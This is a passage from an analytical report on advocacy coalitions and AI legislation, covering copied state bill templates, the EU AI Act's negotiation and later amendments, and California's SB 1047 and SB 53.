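The researchers split each document into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. Software then scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions it would take to turn one into the other. The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences were at least an 80% match for a sentence in the bill.

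| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That makes at most 25 bills, or about 1.4% of the total, since some bills may have matched more than one template. The closest match the researchers describe is the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its section on data security. The ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee both endorsed that bill.

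The test detects copied sentences but not borrowed ideas, and other counts of Workday's influence are higher. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a guide from the Communications Workers of America, warns the union's members about "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* identified similar bills in six states. One of these, in Connecticut, fell below Pham and colleagues' threshold.

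The Record had obtained a draft of Workday's template marked confidential. One clause limited the law to software that a developer had designed, marketed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in an important decision, such as whom to hire. Nearly the same clause appeared in all six states. Critics said employers could escape the law by claiming that a manager had made the final choice, which would be hard to disprove without independent audits. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person remains in charge. It also said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, two of the six states.

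After the story appeared, the number of Workday-like bills fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues think it possible that the press coverage and opposition from advocates contributed "at least partially". The 2025 count covers a shorter period, but that probably explains little of the drop, because legislators had introduced all six of the bills in The Record's story by the middle of February 2024. A bigger problem is that a drop of four bills could easily be chance. Legislators had also found another model in Colorado's broad law on high-risk AI, passed in May 2024. MLex reports that at least 20 other states proposed bills based on it the next year.

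Similar text does not show who copied whom, either. The Lawyers' Committee released its template in December 2023, yet four bills from 2023 match it. Most of these bills probably came before the template or drew on the same earlier text. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about the Workday bills from 2023, some of which may have influenced the template. Their data also end too early to cover the similar bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee that followed California's law on frontier models.

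### One demand for a mass campaign

Public campaigns have different reasons to use the same wording. Voters will not read a bill, but they can remember a demand, and if every town votes on the same question, campaigners can add up the results.

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Local groups in the American nuclear freeze campaign turned it into resolutions with nearly the same wording and took them to town meetings and ballots. In the autumn of 1982, ten states voted on the freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. About 60% of those who voted on it across the country were in favour.

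The votes were advisory, so the movement needed Washington to act, and the demand became weaker there. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution calling on the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. President Reagan endorsed a rival resolution that put off the freeze until the two sides had agreed on cuts to equal and much lower levels. Almost any politician could then claim to support some kind of freeze.

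The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a nuclear freeze resolution in 1982 and passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Before passing it, members added a provision that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Members could support both because the resolution was not binding. The Senate set the freeze aside in October.

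The movement never won a freeze, but it showed that arms control was popular and probably helped push Reagan towards softer language and new talks. Later treaties also depended on a change of leadership in Moscow, so it is hard to say how much the resolutions contributed.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines also had one central demand, which was to end the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Six organisations launched the campaign in 1992. Others could join by endorsing the demand, and then ran their own national campaigns. More than 1,000 had joined by 1997.

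Their demand held up better in negotiations. At the final treaty talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before it had to comply fully. The campaigners' slogan was "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes", so activists from every country could give their governments the same answer. The other governments refused the American terms, and 122 countries signed the treaty that December without the United States.

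The campaign accepted a narrower treaty with fewer member states in exchange for this clarity. The treaty does not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles, and it requires help for victims only from states "in a position to do so". China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, because they feared a Russian attack.

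Differences other than wording probably explain most of the contrast between the two campaigns' results. Many armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, while both superpowers built their defence around nuclear weapons. Willing countries could also ban mines without the rest, but a mutual freeze needed both Washington and Moscow to agree.

Wording still affected how easily politicians could give campaigners less than they had asked for. A ban with an exception for Korea was plainly not total, whereas a promise to decide "when and how" to freeze sounded like a freeze. The slogan "Hold AI companies accountable" has the same weakness, because a legislator could claim to support it by voting for a study. "Report serious harm within 72 hours" is harder to weaken unnoticed, because anyone can check whether a bill contains the deadline.

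### When does sameness look orchestrated?

Legislators often have good reasons to want matching laws. The need for states to have similar laws came up repeatedly when USA TODAY Network reporters interviewed 44 legislators who had backed copied bills, according to a Center for Public Integrity article. Rules that let doctors work across state lines, for example, are useful only if several states adopt them. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative who worked with Workday and other technology companies on his AI bill, told The Record that conflicting state rules would be hard for companies to follow.

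Copied text becomes a liability when legislators or the public discover that someone unexpected wrote it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had put his name to 72 bills based on templates without knowing where they came from. When reporters showed him the list, he said he would reconsider his support for two of them. One called for a constitutional convention, and the other protected a company from asbestos claims.

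Coordination on AI bills has already drawn attacks. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, convened a working group of legislators from many states to align their AI bills, with support from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data policy. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work* describes how free-market groups, including R Street itself, attacked the nonprofit's role in early 2025. The nonprofit's chief executive called it a "neutral facilitator", but in February it withdrew from the working group, saying it wanted to keep being seen as politically neutral. Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill soon afterwards, and a Texas legislator cut most of the provisions from his.

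The attacks may not have caused those setbacks. Consumer groups also disliked the bills, because companies could avoid the requirements by having a person review the software's output, even if that person approved whatever it recommended. A loophole like this in a shared text gives opponents on both sides something to attack in every state at once.

Publishing a template under its author's name offers some protection, because a journalist cannot expose an author who is already known. The number of bills matching Workday's confidential draft fell, but the number matching the template that the Lawyers' Committee published under its own name did not fall in the same way. These counts are too small to prove that secrecy made the difference.

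A clause shared by the union and the safety group is most persuasive if each explains publicly why its own members want it. If both send the same cover letter, or neither will say who drafted the clause, a legislator has reason to wonder whether a single sponsor is behind both groups.

Groups can also agree on what a bill must do without all using the same text. CWA lists protections it wants in workplace AI bills, including bias testing and a right to have a person review any decision. It then points its members to several sources of wording, including a "menu" from a committee of AFL-CIO affiliates and another that a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, is developing. Unions in two states could use these to win the same protections with very differently worded bills.

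## Did divided advocacy weaken the EU AI Act?

Division between safety and rights groups probably did little harm to the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The rights groups suffered their worst defeats on police and border surveillance, even though 115 organisations, including a prominent safety group, had backed the same text on that issue. On general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, the two sides mostly wrote separate papers, and each got part of what it asked for. Division may have mattered more after 2024, when officials settled what the rules would mean in practice and then reopened some of them.

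The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few uses of AI, set strict rules for a list of "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and left most others alone. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament each had to agree on amendments. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) dates the Council's position to December 2022 and Parliament's to June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then bargained in private and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024.

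### What the rights groups asked for

The rights groups worked from joint texts almost from the start. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists the 115 organisations that signed a statement in November 2021 and the ten that drafted it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, appears first in both lists. The other drafters included disability, consumer and migrants' organisations, and the signers ranged from a British union of app drivers to the European Youth Forum.

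The statement had nine goals, and the full version in Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) ties them to changes in particular articles. For example, the Commission proposed banning police from using live remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces, but it allowed broad exceptions. The signers wanted the ban to apply to all users, cover recorded footage and have no exceptions. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition and crime prediction. They called for organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and for people to have a right to an explanation and a remedy.

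The Future of Life Institute, the safety group that later organised the 2023 pause letter, was among the signers of EDRi's statement on bias and discrimination. In *AMA*, an online question session in January 2022, its two EU staff, Brakel and Uuk, said that they had backed the statement and that they coordinated with other technology groups in Brussels.

None of the nine goals concerned general-purpose AI. The rights groups added that topic in July 2023, in a second statement signed by 150 organisations. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Final EU negotiations*, thirteen groups drafted the statement, none of them a safety group. They repeated the demands on surveillance and impact assessments and asked for "a clear set of obligations" on providers of general-purpose systems. They also opposed the Council's recent exemption for AI used for national security and the recent changes by both the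 Council and Parliament to Article 6, which decides what counts as high-risk.

Under the Commission's draft, a system was high-risk if its purpose was on the list. The new version let developers exempt their own systems from the rules by deciding that they posed no significant risk. In September 2023 EDRi coordinated a statement on this clause alone, asking legislators to restore the Commission's wording. Statewatch's *Dangerous loophole in the AI Act must be closed to protect rights* lists 118 signers, including consumer federations, pensioners' associations and a Swedish asthma charity, but no AI safety group.

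### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's proposal based duties on how AI was used, so a company that built a model with no particular use in mind had almost none. A small firm that adapted the model to screen job applicants would have to meet the requirements itself, even if it could not inspect the training data.

Slovenia drafted the first Council text on general purpose AI while chairing the Council in 2021, and the text leaned towards exempting these systems. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a contributor to a forum popular with safety advocates called it a "double-edged sword". Companies could avoid checks on the systems that most needed them, but lawmakers now had an article they could later use to impose duties specific to those systems.

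The Future of Life Institute tried to reverse the article. Its president, Max Tegmark, told a parliamentary hearing that general-purpose systems should meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) then set out draft amendments that would require developers to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and let an outside body check them before sale. The institute made this case without mentioning extinction, citing instead a model's anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data and the burden on small European firms, a point it took from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI.

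In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed making developers demonstrate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain a risk management system. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, reported this under the headline "France backs major FLI position". Lobbyists have an incentive to claim credit, and ALLAI and the conservative parliamentarian Axel Voss had already argued along similar lines. But NEWS.am, summarizing a Politico report, quotes Voss's adviser, Kai Zenner, calling the institute's staff "rather pragmatic" and crediting their legal and technical expertise. The institute probably helped, though it was not alone in pushing for such rules.

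The Council's final position, in December 2022, applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details. But a developer could avoid the requirements by stating in its instructions that nobody should use the system for anything high-risk.

The following April, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and other ethics researchers attacked that clause in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), arguing that a standard legal disclaimer would shift all responsibility to smaller firms that could not examine the model. They wanted a broad definition of general-purpose AI and regulation from the development stage onwards, and warned against relying on narrow tests, which companies could pass as a formality. Four days after the paper's widely reported release date, twelve members of Parliament called for rules on powerful AI, according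 to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). The pause letter had come out only weeks earlier, so it is unclear from the timing which document influenced them.

In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had instead settled on a separate category, "foundation models", whose developers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes EDRi's Sarah Chander complaining that this was "much less broad" than earlier work on general-purpose systems.

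The last dispute came in the closing weeks, when France, Germany and Italy proposed exempting foundation models from binding rules and relying on codes of conduct. On 23 November, leaders of European digital industry associations used DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) to endorse limiting the rules to transparency and to argue that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute replied to the three governments that companies could ignore a voluntary code, and that people downstream could not repair biases or security flaws built into a model. It noted that an alliance representing 45,000 small digital businesses shared its concern about shifting the burden to such businesses.

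The December deal was a compromise. It imposed transparency duties on all developers of general-purpose models but relaxed some of them for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), only GPT-4 met the threshold at the time, and the deal dropped most of Parliament's other binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights.

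### Did the camps coordinate?

AI safety advocates and rights groups worked together to some extent, though more on the rights groups' demands than on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute signed the text from European Digital Rights (EDRi) in 2021. In 2022 it held a workshop for parliamentary assistants on general-purpose AI with Lilian Edwards of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI.

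The April 2023 brief also had signers from both the safety and ethics camps, but those from the safety camp signed only as individuals. They included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Timnit Gebru and other prominent critics of the safety camp also signed. The nine organisations that signed all came from the ethics side or from universities and technology groups close to it. The Future of Life Institute did not sign.

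Three months later the institute published its own demands in *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023). Like Gebru and colleagues, Brakel and Uuk wanted a broad definition and duties on the original developers that a disclaimer could not remove. They went further by wanting outside assessment of every general-purpose system and wanting developers to check who their customers were. They added a warning that small groups might use AI to develop biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

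These demands were separate but overlapped heavily. Conversations with no public record may have contributed to the overlap, but it can be explained without them. A group worried about discrimination and a group worried about weapons both have reason to want the company that trains a model regulated, because that company makes choices its customers cannot undo.

Their reasons still differed widely. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026) compared the arguments of two very active organisations and found a "fundamental cleavage" between traditional digital rights groups and newer groups focused on existential risk. AlgorithmWatch, which had signed the April 2023 brief as an institution, explained its position in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that superintelligence gets too much attention while existing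 models urgently need rules.

### What became law

The table compares the main demands with the Act as adopted in 2024. Most of the outcomes on rights come from Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a scorecard compiled by members of the EDRi-led coalition.

| Demand | Who made it | What the Act says |
|---|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification in public, live or recorded | Rights groups in 2021 and 2023; Future of Life Institute signed in 2021 | Police may use it live for listed purposes; use on recorded footage is high-risk but legal |
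| Ban emotion recognition | Same | Banned in workplaces and schools, but not for police or migration authorities |
| Make users of high-risk systems assess effects on fundamental rights | Same | Included, but with no duty to consult affected people |
| No exemption for national security | Rights groups, 2023 | Full exemption |
| No self-exemption from the high-risk rules (Article 6) | 118 groups, 2023, none of them a safety group | Developers may exempt themselves but must register the decision |
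| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Future of Life Institute from 2021; ethics researchers and rights groups in 2023 | Mainly transparency duties for most models |
| Outside assessment of general-purpose systems | Future of Life Institute | Not required |
| Systemic-risk tier | Not in the institute's papers or the April 2023 brief | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks |

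The tier in the last row is hard to credit to one camp. Brakel and Uuk had argued against dividing general-purpose systems into classes, because developers might choose a business model to avoid the heavier rules. Gebru and colleagues had wanted the general-purpose category to be as wide as possible. Negotiators produced a narrower rule than either had requested.

The rights groups did make gains in other parts of the Act. The final Act contains more bans than the Commission proposed, and *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits organisations including EDRi and Access Now with an important part in protecting fundamental rights. The groups claim they persuaded lawmakers to add the impact assessments and to require public bodies to register the high-risk systems they use.

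### Security interests, industry and ChatGPT

The fight over police surveillance suggests that division was not the main problem. Advocates had identical text, a very broad coalition and Parliament on their side. Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a position that included a full ban on live biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The final text, *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, still allows police to use the technology to prevent a terrorist attack or to find someone suspected of certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

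Emotion recognition is a more telling case, because the same organisations asked for one ban in one document and got it for employers and schools but not for police and border authorities. The coalition was equally united on both, so its unity cannot explain the difference. Two other provisions are also weaker for police and migration authorities. Public bodies must enter their high-risk systems in a public database, but these authorities use a closed section of it. Users of high-risk systems must generally publish a summary of their impact assessments, but these authorities need not.

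*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2024) traced how the text changed at each stage and reached a similar conclusion. Parliament strengthened protection for fundamental rights in many areas, but the Council had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security, because governments did not want to give up authority to the EU. A safety group's signature would have done little to change the governments' position, and the rights groups already had such a signature on biometrics.

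Industry lobbying is a better explanation for the losses on Article 6 and foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, so its judgements are partisan, but it counts meetings that officials disclosed. In *Byte by byte*, it found that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. It later put the corporate share for the whole year lower, at 78%. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of articles, in the same four-column format that the negotiators used.

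France's change of position shows how company interests could influence a government. In 2022 France proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI, and in late 2023 it tried to remove them. Advocates had not become noticeably more divided in between. But Mistral, a French company that builds such models, was founded in April 2023. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had said in 2022, as a French minister, that "we need more regulation". The German developer Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The comparison is imperfect because France chaired the Council when it made the 2022 proposal, and a chair is supposed to broker a compromise and may propose text it does not much like.

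ChatGPT's timing also mattered. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* cites Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's principal drafter, who recalled that the Council was a week from finishing its draft when the chatbot appeared. He blamed it for "enormous time pressure" and said it fuelled apocalyptic scenarios. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) also observes that the popularity of such systems surprised legislators. The Council had already been working on general-purpose AI for a year, so ChatGPT cannot explain why the Act covered it, but it does help explain why a technical question became a central one. The attention also brought in opponents. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month that year, just as their negotiators were proposing the strictest rules.

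Division therefore played a smaller role, though it may still have had some effect. Civil society had about one in ten of Parliament's meetings on AI in 2023, so time with one camp may have meant less time with the other. Fenner thinks that with so little room for civil society, one camp's idea of risk is likely to prevail, but her study maps how the organisations argued, not how lawmakers responded. The camps also missed a chance to share work. EDRi's coalition could have added a clause on general-purpose models to its 2021 text, with help from a signatory already lobbying on the subject, and circulated it a year before ChatGPT was released.

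The December deal offers the best argument that division did harm. Negotiators kept a tier that matched many of the safety groups' concerns and dropped most of the fundamental-rights checks that Parliament had wanted for foundation models. That outcome might have been harder to reach if the two camps had shared a set of minimum demands and each had refused any deal that abandoned the other. But the Future of Life Institute had publicly asked for duties on all general-purpose systems and praised Parliament's obligations, so there is no sign that it traded away the rights groups' demands.

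### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should assess systemic risk, leaving that to a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply. As written, the duty to assess this risk covers both camps' concerns, because the Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety.

The earlier dispute resumed when the Code was being drafted. Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported that in March 2025 lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU would weaken the rules under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded in their investigation *Coded for Privileged Access*, based on interviews and lobbying papers, that large developers had structural advantages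 throughout the drafting and won a weaker text.

The final version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gave more weight to the concerns of safety advocates than to those of rights advocates. It names four risks that signatories with the largest models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not on the list, and although companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, they have more discretion over whether to treat them as systemic.

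Safety groups could accept that list more easily than rights groups could. If a joint position could have changed the result at any point, it was probably here, because officials could satisfy one camp while placing little burden on the companies. Company and American pressure would have existed either way, so the outcome does not prove that division caused the gap.

### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which it presented as simplification. More than 133 organisations and experts had already urged the Commission not to reopen the law.

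One of the proposals concerned the Article 6 exemption that the rights groups had fought in 2023. Under Article 49(2), developers who use the exemption to classify their system as not high-risk must record that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to delete this requirement. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* reports that more than 50 organisations and experts opposed the change, including public-service unions and the European consumer organisation BEUC. They noted that, by the Commission's own estimate, it would save a company about €100, or two and a half hours of work.

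Parliament and the Council both restored the duty in their negotiating positions, though they cut the amount of information developers would have to enter. The 2023 statement on Article 6 failed, even though more than twice as many organisations supported it. No safety group signed either text, and many of the same rights groups signed both. The difference was that companies had much less to lose in 2026, when removing the duty would have saved them only a few hours of paperwork, than in 2023, when they could have avoided all the high-risk rules.

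A second letter, from April 2026, went further and called on the EU institutions to reject the whole package. Its 41 signers included EDRi but, again, no safety group. This joint opposition failed. Negotiations broke down that spring over machinery and medical devices, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported, but the institutions later agreed on amendments. According to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, these postponed some provisions, exempted industrial machinery and eased the rules for smaller companies. They also banned AI tools that generate sexual images of children or nude images of real people without their consent, which neither letter had requested.

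The Future of Life Institute still worked on the Act and maintained a widely used online guide to its text, but it signed neither letter. The rules it had lobbied for, on general-purpose models, were in less danger. The Commission's powers over those models took effect in August 2026, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* describes fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers that refuse requests for information or evaluation. The April letter was mainly about high-risk systems in places such as schools and hospitals, which may be why the rights groups fought the amendments without the safety groups.

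## Why did California's SB 1047 fail and SB 53 pass?

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier models, both written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Safety groups and unions backed a single text both times, so unity alone cannot explain why only one became law. The most likely reason is that SB 53 required much less of companies and drew on advice Newsom had commissioned.

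Both bills passed the legislature by wide margins. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records votes for SB 53 of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. An explanation therefore mainly has to account for why the governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53.

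### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered developers that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

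The bill would also have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model. It would have given legal protection to employees who reported violations, and had the state plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups.

SB 1047 became stricter before it became milder. An early version exempted developers who certified, before training a model, that it would not be dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business lobby, pointed out that nobody could test a model that did not yet exist. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) dealt with this by removing the exemption, so every covered developer would have to assess its models. The committee also required outside audits and let a new state division adjust the computing threshold.

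Later amendments mostly helped developers. The June text required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, while the final text required "reasonable care". Kohler and Klaus (2024) observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that American tort law already expects companies to take reasonable care, so the bill would largely have clarified an existing duty. Wiener also replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Another change put a nine-member board in charge of oversight, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

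The remaining penalties were large. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent danger, its developer could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a $100 million model, the cheapest the bill covered, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

### What the supporters wanted

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they helped write and promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety group, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, wanted rules against catastrophic harm. Economic Security California Action, part of the progressive Economic Security Project Action, had a different priority. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits it with the idea for CalCompute and reports that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list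 with that of the safety groups. The sponsors thus agreed on one text by bargaining, with each backing clauses that mattered more to another.

In June 2024 the Assembly committee listed 39 supporters of SB 1047. Most were safety groups, research organisations and small technology firms, and the only union was the California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). The coalition grew quickly over the summer. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors listed SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions as supporters. They also listed the National Organization for Women, ParentsTogether, more than 180 artists, at least 120 employees of leading AI companies, and over 70 academics, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

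These supporters did not all want the same thing. The researchers and AI company employees had professional reasons to care about testing. The actors were probably most worried about having their voices copied and losing their jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. Astral Codex Ten drew that impression from the union's letter to Newsom, though actors showed more interest in catastrophic risk in a later open letter. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill, observed that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and supported SB 1047 anyway. Ball disliked the alliance and Astral Codex Ten welcomed it, which makes their agreement about the actors' motives more credible.

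The unions' motives are less clear. CalCompute may have appealed to SEIU, which represents many public employees, because the June text called for a study of how the cluster might help keep technology workers in public jobs. The sponsors listed the women's and parents' organisations without giving those groups' reasons. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action described the fight as one against a rich industry that wanted no rules, and a union or a women's group could share that view without having an opinion on computing thresholds.

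The registered supporters had all formally backed identical text, but passage seems to have mattered more to the actors than any particular clause. Anthropic paid much closer attention to the wording. It asked for changes, got some of them and then offered what THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) calls cautious support.

### Who opposed it or held back

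OpenAI, Meta, the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047. They argued that its liability rules and thresholds would burden smaller developers. CalChamber, writing for a group of trade associations, objected that developers could be punished for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations eventually registered their opposition.

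Advocates of open-source AI objected that a developer cannot control what happens to a model after publishing it for anyone to download. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development but asked Wiener to protect the open-source community. The Assembly committee replied that the bill would require a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still warned that the bill would concentrate AI further in a few large companies, and asked Newsom to look for alternatives that dealt with "concrete AI risks".

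Among the rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, and Oakland Privacy registered as "support if amended", but that label made them sound more supportive than they were. In a letter to the state Senate in March 2024, EFF (2024) asked Wiener to amend the bill to focus on CalCompute. That change would have removed almost everything the safety groups wanted.

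EFF argued that focusing on long-term catastrophes drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. It also found the bill's definitions too vague and feared that only the richest companies would know how to comply. It objected on civil liberties grounds that cluster operators would have to keep customer records for seven years and that officials might gain the power to shut down models people were using legally.

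EFF also cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that safety is not a property of a model. Their example was a phishing email, which looks like any other email except for the harmful page it links to, so a model could reliably refuse to write one only by refusing to write emails at all. The example works well against a duty to prevent every misuse, but less well against a duty to test for help with biological weapons, where the dangerous information may be in the model's own answer.

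Democrats on the U.S. House Science Committee similarly complained that the bill addressed speculative misuse ahead of demonstrable misuse such as scams and non-consensual pornography. They said they would support CalCompute and the bill's whistleblower protections.

The committee's lists of supporters and opponents for SB 1047 and SB 53 do not include the ACLU. Rights advocates had other bills to consider in 2024. Pluribus News reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions failed in the legislature that year without a final vote. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly committee that tightened SB 1047. Her bill was much closer to the rights groups' concerns than SB 1047, the safety groups' main bill, which the governor vetoed in the same session.

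### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law that covered only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

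The reasoning in Newsom's veto message resembles arguments from both rights groups and industry. Civil rights organisations often want laws tied to particular uses of AI, such as hiring or renting. CalChamber had made nearly the same argument when it objected that SB 1047 regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The message does not include EFF's distinctive points about privacy and government power. It is therefore poor evidence that criticism from rights groups persuaded Newsom, or that he would have signed the bill if safety and rights groups had united behind it.

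Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone sincerely wanted SB 1047 to cover smaller models. CalChamber told legislators in 2025 that small developers could build risky models, and that it had taken the same position on SB 1047, but it was not asking for a tougher law overall. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is better evidence of whether he held this objection. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applied its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If Newsom had found it unacceptable to single out the largest developers, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

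Wiener complained that the veto message faulted his bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to amend the text. The blog's anonymous sources blamed lobbying by wealthy technology investors with ties to Newsom. That is possible, but the sources were on the losing side and offered no direct evidence of what changed his mind.

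### Starting again with the popular parts

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that a group of experts would advise the state on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Advocates meanwhile argued about what to do next. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with safety advocates, asked whether they should join "a popular front" for one large bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and ethics groups. Ball instead proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and looking for agreement on each.

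Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was closer to Ball's plan. It started in 2025 with only CalCompute and whistleblower protection, the two parts of SB 1047 that the House Democrats had said they would support. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to the bill. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted changes to SB 1047, supported SB 53 without conditions, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0.

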